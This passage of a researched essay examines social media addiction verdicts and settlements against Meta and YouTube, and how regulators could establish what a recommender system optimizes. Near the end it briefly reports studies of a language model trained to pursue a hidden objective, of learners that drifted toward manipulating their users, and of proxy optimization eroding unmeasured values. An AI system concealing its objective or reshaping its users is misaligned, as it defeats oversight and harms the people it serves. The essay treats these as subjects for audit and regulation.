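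The jury answered yes to every question. It set compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $0.9 million against YouTube, bringing the total to $6 million. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), though an appeals court still could.

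Six million dollars is very little to either company, but the case was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps the parties to many similar lawsuits estimate what their claims are worth.

### Unreasonable design instead of addiction

The verdict did not require the jury to decide whether K.G.M. had a recognized disorder. Negligence law asks whether the company took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of this in 1947, when he wrote that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution and

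B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an injury without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that turning off autoplay for minors would cost a company $20 million a year and spare 12 teenagers an injury worth $3 million each, the compensation in Los Angeles. The expected loss is $36 million, so keeping autoplay is unreasonable. If it would spare only five teenagers, the expected loss is $15 million and keeping autoplay is reasonable. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows that the answer depends on how many injuries the feature adds, which few studies have measured.

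A product-defect claim is more directly about the design. Under California law, plaintiffs can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in Los Angeles, dismissed the product-defect claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims proceed. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing similar cases in Oakland, examined the features one at a time and allowed some product-defect claims.

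Under either theory the plaintiff must also prove causation, which in California means showing that the design was a *substantial factor* in the harm. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. A company can therefore be liable to someone who was already depressed if its design made the depression worse. Under a long-standing rule, defendants are liable even when the victim was unusually vulnerable, so it is no defense that the worst-affected users were unhappy before they signed up.

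### New Mexico's two decisions

The jury in Santa Fe decided an even less clinical question. New Mexico had sued Meta for misleading consumers, and the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it if informed. They arrived at 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each:

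75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The 75,000 figure counts children whom Meta misled. It does not measure how many used Instagram compulsively or became ill.

In May the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, heard a second phase without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. On 6 August he ruled that they were. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, on top of the penalties (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). Of this, $420 million is for treating young people, according to rawveg's *Meta Pays 567 Million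 Dollars*.

Biedscheid's ruling covers more than compulsive use. Much of the evidence was about adults who sexually exploit children, including a 2019 internal test in which teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers". A child who opens the app for only five minutes a day can be exploited this way. The $567 million is therefore not a measure of what compulsive use alone costs New Mexico.

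### What the experts said about addiction

Before an expert testifies, the judge decides whether the jury should hear the opinion. California judges must exclude opinions that rest on speculation, but they may not exclude one merely because they find a rival expert more convincing. Kuhl let Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who directs Stanford's addiction medicine programme, testify for K.G.M. Experts can therefore testify about addiction even when the diagnosis is unsettled, and lay jurors may have to choose between positions that specialists still dispute. The plaintiffs answer that a civil claim need only be more likely true than not, and that waiting for researchers to agree would leave injured people without compensation in the meantime.

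Lembke also testified in New Mexico, where she described "an explosion of people presenting with addiction" to digital media, including social media. A clinician is well placed to report this, but patient numbers also depend on who seeks help, as they do at the gaming clinics. For Meta, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles jury that people can use Instagram more than they feel good about, and distinguished this "problematic use" from clinical addiction. He is not a clinician and has an obvious interest, but many researchers make the same distinction.

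The witnesses in Santa Fe disagreed more about why teenagers are struggling than about whether they are. Jean Twenge, a psychologist testifying for the state, said that most long-term studies show social media use leading to depression, and that people who cut down in experiments become less lonely and depressed. The Digital Addiction experiment, a short study of adults, found no significant change in depression. Meta introduced as evidence a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that the research did not show social media causing changes in adolescent health across the population. The report also lists other proposed causes of the decline in teenagers' mental health, such as gun violence, poverty and isolation.

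Zachary Ward, another of the state's experts, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils to estimate the size of the effect. Ward concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, the share was 21%. These figures imply that nearly half of children that age have a mental health concern, so the category is broad.

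The 21% depends heavily on whether the analysis has isolated the effect of social media. A standard formula for such a share is

attributable share = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the proportion of children who use social media and R is how many times as likely users are to have a concern as similar non-users. With p at 95%, a share of 21% corresponds to an R of about 1.28. If half of that excess risk arose because troubled children turn to social media, R would be 1.14 and the share about 12%. Ward adjusted for the other factors that the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, so it does not isolate Meta's contribution or the effect of any feature.

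### Documents about targets and young users

Lawsuits give plaintiffs access to internal records that outside researchers almost never see. The New Mexico court relied on several by Meta's own staff:

| Document | What Meta's staff wrote |
|---|---|
| Internal report, 2018 | Autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications are "addictive-like" |
| "Teen Fundamentals", May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent; teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable" |
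| "Late Night Use", August 2022 | In one week, 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and 7.4% were active at hours likely to displace sleep |
| "Youth Well-being", June 2023 | The youngest users report the most interference with their lives; teenagers' ranking is "especially driven by engagement terms" |

In Los Angeles, K.G.M.'s lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg about emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he set goals of increasing usage time by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had since stopped giving teams such goals. The lawyers also produced a later document that set milestones for Instagram's average daily use, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

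These records are strong evidence that Meta wanted people, including teenagers, to use its products more, and that some employees had warned about how it pursued that goal. They are weaker evidence of the kind of purpose a statute might require. The 46-minute milestone is a target for engagement, and users might welcome some of the six extra minutes. The records would fit a rule based on knowledge much better, because a company that has counted the teenagers it is probably keeping awake cannot easily claim that it did not foresee the harm.

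The judge in Santa Fe also read too much into some numbers. Biedscheid took it as confirmation of problematic use that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time spent were on Facebook for at least 290 minutes a day. That is a lot of time, but every service has a top 1%, and Facebook's own survey found that time spent is a poor sign of who has a problem. The 18.3% figure is based on behaviour that staff associated with problematic use, so it is not a count of teenagers who have lost control and suffered as a result.

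### Other causes in one person's life

Meta told the Los Angeles jury that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyers added that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about one minute a day on average. K.G.M.'s side answered that a child with a difficult home is more vulnerable to such a product, and that the law required only that the product be a substantial factor in causing her harm.

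Statistics about a population can help with this question, but less than they seem to. Take again the two invented services, on which autoplay accounts for 10 of 300 compulsive users at service A and 120 of 200 at service B. If a plaintiff is a typical compulsive user, the chance that autoplay made the difference is

- service A: 10 / 300 ≈ 3%
- service B: 120 / 200 = 60%

Only the second figure exceeds 50%, the usual civil standard of proof. A feature has to more than double the number of cases before statistics alone can prove that it caused a typical one. Even if Ward's estimate is right, it would not prove any single child's case, because 79% of the children with a mental health concern would have had one anyway. A state suing over the whole population can use the estimate, but a plaintiff like K.G.M. needs evidence about her own life, such as whether her symptoms followed her use and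 eased when she stopped.

### Separating the design from the content

The companies' main legal defence is Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for other people's posts. They argue that a feed harms people only through the posts in it, since nobody would scroll for hours through a feed with no posts. Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the company's own design.

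The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of that reply in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents of two young men killed in a high-speed crash said the filter had encouraged users to drive over 100 miles an hour. The court allowed the claim because Snap could have made the product safer without changing anything its users posted. This argument is harder to make against endless scrolling, which does nothing without posts. The shares of compulsive users in this table are invented.

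| | Feed stops after 20 videos | Feed never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Dull videos | 1% | 1% |
| Gripping videos | 1% | 4% |

The three additional percentage points require both gripping videos and an endless feed, so the harm can't be divided into a share from design and a share from content. A court can still ask whether the company could have prevented the harm without removing or demoting anyone's video. It could have done so by removing the endless feed, but not by changing the ranking, because any change to the ranking changes which videos people see.

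Judges have differed on which design claims Section 230 bars. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers held that it barred claims over endless feeds, but not claims over weak parental controls or missing tools for limiting time. Kuhl let the Los Angeles jury consider endless scrolling, but told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content K.G.M. saw. In New Mexico, Biedscheid rejected the Section 230 defence because the state was suing over "various platform designs and features, rather than third-party content", according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*.

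But Biedscheid refused to order changes to autoplay or the recommendation algorithm, because these had "clear Section 230 and First Amendment implications". He wrote that rules on industry-wide features should come from legislators or the executive, and that changing them at one company might put it at an unreasonable competitive disadvantage. This refusal fits awkwardly with the rest of the ruling, because if an order to change the algorithm would interfere with how Meta presents other people's speech, a large payment for having used it puts pressure on the same choice. In *Lessons from New Mexico*, Calvert (2026) objects even to the changes Biedscheid did order, arguing that judges should not use nuisance law to redesign services built around speech. The state could reply that a payment alone would let Meta treat the harm as a cost of doing business.

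### What a designer can learn from a verdict

The Los Angeles jury answered a question about the "design or operation" of each service as a whole. K.G.M.'s lawyers had blamed at least five features, and a yes is consistent with jurors having objected to any one of them or to any combination. Five features give

2⁵ − 1 = 31

possible combinations. An engineer at YouTube who reads the verdict cannot tell whether removing autoplay would have changed it, or whether a warning would have been enough. Nor does it help with the formula behind the feed. In New Mexico, Arvind Narayanan, who testified for the state on recommendation algorithms, described several alternatives, such as optimizing for educational goals, asking users more often what they value, and measuring that value over the long run. The court cited this testimony but did not order Meta to adopt any of the alternatives.

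Biedscheid's order includes warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in New Mexico. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that Meta has no deadline for these changes and plans to appeal. The limit averages three hours a day, but a teenager could use it up in nine days by spending ten hours a day.

The most detailed design terms come from a case that settled before a verdict. Dozens of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed features that drove compulsive use and that it hid the risks. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers mostly rejected both sides' attempts to win without a trial, and that the jury would be advisory, so the judge could depart from its findings. The trial began on 18 August 2026 with the claims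 of four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey), and Meta settled eight days later. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement, worth up to $17.1 billion, covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case the same day. The table compares the deal's terms, as listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), with California's SB 976.

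| | SB 976 | Settlement, for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | One hour on addictive feeds, unless a parent changes it | Two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No block on use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it |
| Notifications | Limits blocked in court | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
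| Like counts | Rule blocked in court | Hidden |
| Personalized feed | Forbidden without a parent's consent | Allowed, but users can choose a feed without personalization |

California thus obtained by agreement two kinds of restriction that federal courts had blocked in its statute. The district court had blocked the limits on notifications, and the Ninth Circuit had blocked the rule on like counts. Because Meta consented, no court had to decide whether a state could impose these restrictions on an unwilling company. An independent auditor will also check Meta's compliance, which neither jury could have ordered.

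The settlement restricts the feed less than the statute does. Rubinowitz, a critic quoted by Techopedia, complains that endless scrolling and the personalized feed remain, and that autoplay stays on unless a parent turns it off. Meta can still use predicted viewing time to rank what a teenager sees during the two hours allowed, although the cap reduces how much it can gain by doing so.

The settlement also deals with the competitive problem that troubled Biedscheid. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Until then, a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

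## Finding out what a system is optimizing

The trials gave plaintiffs access to emails and internal reports, but a regulator cannot wait for a lawsuit over every feed. If a law forbids a target, such as maximizing minors' time on a service, someone has to establish that a particular system has that target. The system's behaviour alone may not reveal it, because different targets can produce exactly the same behaviour.

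### Why behaviour does not reveal the target

In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, the target is a *reward*, a number that the software receives after each step. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to change the rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The new reward is

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward for a step, and s and s' are the situations before and after the step. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

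The added terms cancel over a session because the system gains a bonus when it enters a situation and loses it when it leaves. Only the number for the starting situation remains, and it is the same whatever the system does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the value of every strategy therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, no other change of this step-by-step kind is guaranteed to preserve the best strategy in every environment, a result that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates.

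Suppose a feed can open a session with a cooking lesson or a prank. If it shows the lesson, the user watches for 4 minutes and ends up content. If it shows the prank, the user watches for 5 minutes and ends up restless. The session ends after the next video, which a content user watches for 6 minutes and a restless user for 2. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 3 for a content user, −4 for a restless user, and 0 at the start and end. An engineer could reasonably call R' a prediction of satisfaction, because it rewards videos that leave people content.

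| | First video | Second video | Session total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson first, minutes (R) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Lesson first, predicted satisfaction (R') | 4 + 3 − 0 = 7 | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 | 10 |
| Prank first, minutes (R) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Prank first, predicted satisfaction (R') | 5 − 4 − 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 | 7 |

A system that maximizes minutes over the session and one that maximizes predicted satisfaction would both show the lesson first. If they also made the same choice for every other video, no test of the feed could tell them apart. A statute against maximizing minutes would still forbid only the first system.

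Most pairs of targets match less closely. A satisfaction score based on surveys ranks videos in the same order as minutes watched only when the videos people watch longest are also the ones they are gladdest to have seen. An investigator can separate those two targets by finding videos that they rank differently, such as a short one that answers a user's question so the user can leave.

The example also assumes that the system is good at pursuing its target. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by its reward function and its *planner*, the possibly flawed procedure that turns the reward function into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the planner is strange enough. A teenager who scrolls until 3 a.m. may be doing what she wants, or she may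 want to sleep and be bad at acting on that.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest, because some absurd explanations are very simple. An agent that wants nothing and just happens to act this way is simpler to describe than a person with wishes and biases. An agent that wants the opposite of what the teenager wants, and always does the opposite of what it wants, is about as simple to describe as she is. Part of the argument is informal, since simplicity depends on the language of the description. But even perfect knowledge of the behaviour leaves the choice open, and that point doesn't depend on a theorem about simplicity.

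A company can exploit the same ambiguity. If its feed keeps children awake, a regulator may conclude that the company built it to maximize minutes of use and succeeded, while the company says it was trying to maximize well-being and did so badly. People and courts judge motives every day, but they rely on shared assumptions about how people think. With software, an investigator can examine the training procedure instead, because engineers wrote it down.

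### Code and ranking weights

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of recommender code that X published in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the model, data or setting behind it. In 13 cases they could trace no further because they reached something X had not released.

One of these gaps was the actual weights in the system's objective. The ranking formula combines predictions using 30 weights, which all default to 0.0 in the code because X sets the real values while the system is running. Five of the weights concern viewing time, and each can take any value from 0 to 1,000. The published code could therefore produce a feed that ignores viewing time or one that ranks posts almost entirely by it.

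In August 2026, X released working weights as part of a rewritten version of the code, which Bekavac and Mayer did not study. This closes the largest gap for one company, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the version in use. Old code can also mislead them. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in 2023 software that the 2025 timeline no longer used. An investigator who did not realize the software was out of use could accuse a company of pursuing a target it had already dropped.

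Language models make it harder to find out what a system is optimizing. X's code can attach labels from its Grok model to each post, including labels for "slop" and low quality, but the release does not define these labels. Publishing the model would help, but running it again on the same post might produce a different label. If a company used such a model to judge which posts are "engaging", part of the objective would be inside the model, and a list of weights would not show it.

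### The numbers that decide a launch

A system's weights show what it rewards today, but not why the company chose them. Large platforms mostly choose weights by running randomized experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities said about this practice at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months.

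A team may use a single number, called the *overall evaluation criterion*, to decide whether a change has succeeded. In Sigerson and colleagues' standard example, a team has seven days of clicks, comments and return visits and wants to predict how a new ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later.

A launch criterion can act as a target even if it appears nowhere in the ranking formula. Suppose a feed ranks videos by predicted satisfaction, and the company tests 200 changes to it in a year and launches every one that raises viewing time. If the effects on viewing time follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, about 100 changes will pass, and they will add 0.08% each on average:

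100 × 0.08% = 8%

Viewing time would grow by about 8% in a year if the company measures the effects accurately and the effects add up. An inspector who read only the ranking code would find no mention of minutes.

Launch records are therefore some of the best evidence of what a company pursues. They are dated and specific, and staff use them to make decisions rather than to impress anyone. But they are not conclusive. The workshop participants agreed that managers also weigh costs and benefits the metrics leave out.

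A single decision can also mislead a regulator about what a company is optimizing. When Facebook limited notifications to those it considered relevant, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", it lost 0.5% of watch time after three weeks but more than recovered it within three months. A company could present either change as a sacrifice for its users, although it may have expected to gain in the long run. The participants thought such reversals were rare and mainly limited to particular cases, such as changes to content quality. A regulator should therefore ask for the long-term metric as well as the short-test result.

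Some legislators want platforms to publish this information. A Minnesota statute, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), as worded before its latest amendment, requires platforms to explain how they weight content quality and users' stated preferences against other ranking signals. They must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and publish statistics on time spent, up to the heaviest 0.1% of accounts. But the experimental results they must publish concern how people engage with high- or low-quality content, content that does or does not match their stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's rules. A company could comply without disclosing how an experiment affected total viewing time, or which metric it used to decide whether to launch the change.

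### Test accounts

Outsiders without access to a company's records can create accounts, operate them with software, and see what the feed shows them. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues did this with TikTok's phone app in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). They also found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts. This let them treat identical accounts differently and attribute later differences in the feeds to the treatment.

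They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account first watched 25 search results on its topic, then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Sports betting made up 44.5% of the sports betting account's feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures for cooking were 44.5% and 8.5%.

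Kaplan and colleagues then tested how well users can undo this. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". Later, some accounts that had been skipping their topic began to watch it again. In 11 of the 15 runs, they received significantly more of it than identical accounts that kept skipping.

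This is good evidence that the feed reacts strongly to viewing, but it doesn't show what the system is optimizing. A system that maximizes minutes would react this way, and so would one that treats viewing as a sign of what people enjoy. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users do much that the study's software accounts did not, such as following creators and finding new interests. A software account also can't lose sleep or fail at school, so it can't show whether anyone's use is compulsive. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) lists short-lived results and low reproducibility among the other weaknesses of current audits.

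The technique is much better suited to a rule about data, such as California's SB 976. An inspector could copy one account, give the copies different viewing histories, and compare their feeds. If the feeds differed by more than chance would explain, the service would be using those histories. The company could then hardly deny that it personalizes the feed, though it could still argue that an exemption applies.

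### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The Act does not specify whether the data can include source code, though Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in it excludes code. They propose using gaps like the 13 they found as a list of what to request.

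The procedure opened in October 2025 and has been slow. One team, two of whose members had taken part in a pilot, applied for TikTok data on the first day. It waited about 80 working days for an answer, and its application failed on five of seven points, including independence from commercial interests and data security (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had received any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). On 19 May, the Commission had held a roundtable with the platforms to speed up the first requests.

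Strict vetting is reasonable when the data may include what teenagers watch at night, but Article 40 has so far produced little evidence. Regulators have stronger powers of their own, since they can require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender. For its preliminary findings against TikTok, the European Commission analysed the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to several requests for information. Such evidence can show whether TikTok looked into a risk properly, but it may not prove a forbidden purpose.

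### Experiments on real users

An experiment can measure how a ranking affects people if someone can change the ranking. Companies run such experiments constantly but seldom let outsiders take part. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) calls Meta's partnership with academics during the 2020 US election the most notable exception. Companies have also described some of their own tests. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and these users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to stay. So ranking as a whole raises use, though the normal feeds in these tests ranked content by much more than predicted engagement.

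*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed people's social media feeds without the platforms' cooperation. Market research firms recruited adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, and the participants installed a browser extension. The extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items in each feed, and the researchers' server reordered, removed or added posts before the participant saw them. The analysis covers the 9,386 participants who kept the extension for at least a week and answered at least one survey, out of the 17,095 who installed it.

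The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A randomly chosen group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else received one of five alternatives:

- posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning moved up;
- the same, with insults and outrage also moved down;
- posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, in place of other political posts;
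- posts likely to appeal to both parties, in place of other political posts;
- added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties' supporters by a very small amount, 0.027 standard deviations. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), and their well-being did not change detectably. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X.

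The result for X matters here, though it is small. If X's ranking had maximized time on desktop computers, outsiders who rearranged it for other reasons should have reduced that time. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a feed ranked by engagement maximizes minutes. X may have been optimizing for replies or time on phones, or optimizing for minutes badly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, which makes it an example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

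This method is of little use to a regulator concerned with teenagers. The participants were adults, and the extension could not change feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. The experiment also did not measure compulsive use.

### When the stated objective is not enough

Even if a regulator obtained everything, including the code, the weights and the launch records, a system that learns could still behave in ways that aren't in its written objective. For example, if a company judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can score better by improving its predictions or by changing its users so they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found in simulations that the training method can affect which of these happens, even when the metric stays the same.

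In one test, an action takes half a point from the learner now and gives it a full point on the next step. A learner trained to maximize only the current step's reward should avoid the action, and learners trained in the usual way almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often took the action, although the reward was the same as before.

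Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only in those that were right more than 60% of the time. They also tried moving the learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

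Krueger and colleagues built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how strongly real feeds change people. But its results mean that two companies could truthfully report the same objective while only one of their systems had learned to change its users. A company that tests thousands of versions of a feed and keeps the most successful ones is doing something like population-based training, and might get a similar result without intending it.

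In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that they kept secret, then asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. An outsider with test accounts is in roughly the fourth team's position, although one failure is weak evidence about how much access matters. Unlike the teams, a regulator would also not know in advance that there was anything to find.

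### What a regulator can check now

The four kinds of rule differ greatly in how much it costs to check them.

| What the rule names | What an inspector would examine | Cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Design feature | The product, plus copied test accounts if the rule restricts personal data | A small technical team, with no help from the company |
| Amount of use | Usage logs, or test accounts left running past the limit | Low for each account, but higher if the rule needs users' real ages or their total across services |
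| Effect | A randomized experiment that measures harm | Tens or hundreds of thousands of users in each group, and the company's cooperation |
| Purpose | Launch criteria, internal messages and training methods | Legal power to demand records, and probably months or years of dispute |

Rules on features and on hours are therefore enforceable today. Outsiders could not enforce a rule on effects, even with an experiment as large as the one by Stray and colleagues. If researchers split 9,386 people into two equal groups and identified every compulsive user without error, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of compulsive users from 3% to about 4.1%. They would probably miss the rise from 3% to 3.3% in the earlier autoplay example.

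A rule about a system's purpose is the hardest kind to check, because an inspector cannot tell the purpose from the feed. A drafter could make it easier to check by regulating something the company records instead of its state of mind. For example, the rule could say "No provider shall use minors' viewing time as a criterion for launching a change to a recommender system." An inspector with access to the company's experiment records could check most of that in an afternoon.

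## How a forbidden target returns through permitted metrics

If the company obeys this rule, its engineers will use another metric to decide which changes to launch, and most metrics that matter to an advertising business rise and fall with viewing time.

### Two items and three rules

An invented feed can put either of two items at the top.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
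| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Viewers who return the next day | 60% | 40% |

A feed that maximizes viewing time shows item A. If a law forbids that target but allows the company to maximize return visits, the company stops counting minutes but still shows item A and loses no viewing time. If the share of viewers who return is the same each day, at 60% for item A, a viewer of item A stays for 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 days on average and watches for 30 minutes in all. A viewer of item B stays for about 1.7 days and watches for less than 7 minutes.

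Suppose the law also requires a satisfaction score of at least 4. Item A averages 3.0, so item B replaces it at the top. But perhaps half of item A's viewers watch in the afternoon and rate it 4.1, while the other half watch after midnight and rate it 1.9. If the company sends the survey only in the afternoon, item A's score rises to 4.1 and it returns to the top. Nobody has falsified an answer, and the company can say that it didn't want to disturb people at night.

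The same thing can happen across many launches. In the earlier example, a company tested 200 changes a year, launched every one that increased viewing time, and raised it by about 8%. Suppose the company instead launches every change that increases return visits, without looking at viewing time. If a change's effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.7, viewing time still grows by about 0.7 × 8%, or 5.6%.

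The 0.7 is invented, but minutes and return visits tend to move together when the whole ranking changes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites experiments from 2020 in which roughly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in the long-running tests described earlier were also less likely to stay. The effects of smaller changes are less predictable. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, they saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years.

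In Tech Policy Press' *ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray argues that people who come back to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This is a reason to permit return visits as a metric. His argument holds for most users, but compulsive users also come back.

A protective feature can also be designed to maximize engagement. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) presents an algorithm that times each user's break prompts to maximize long-term engagement. In its model, interest falls as people consume content and recovers while they rest, so a well-timed break can increase use in the long run. The algorithm beat short-sighted alternatives in simulations built on two real datasets. Users might welcome such breaks, but a platform could satisfy a law requiring "meaningful breaks" with a schedule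 designed to bring children back.

### What happens to the things a target omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem in general terms. In the model, people value L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so no one can raise every attribute forever. A designer builds a proxy from only J of the L attributes, and a machine keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

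One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The starting values below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

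| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the feed starts with plenty of variety but little that engages people. Beyond the best point, it keeps raising the proxy while diversity and well-being fall.

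In this example the loss stops at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be unlimited: whatever level of utility someone names, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below it. The result needs three conditions. The machine must pursue the proxy as far as it will go, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Trading ever more of one attribute for another must also become a bad bargain in the end. (Formally, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set for every u.)

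The condition about bad bargains fits a feed well, since a fifth hour of videos is worth less than the first and each additional hour of lost sleep does more harm than the last. Unlimited loss fits less well, because a teenager's sleep can only fall to zero. A regulator would want to act long before sleep reached zero, so the rise and fall in the table is more useful than the theorem's extreme case.

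Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The other is for a person to keep revising the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. If the machine might waste something, the only choice certain to do no harm is to switch it off at once.

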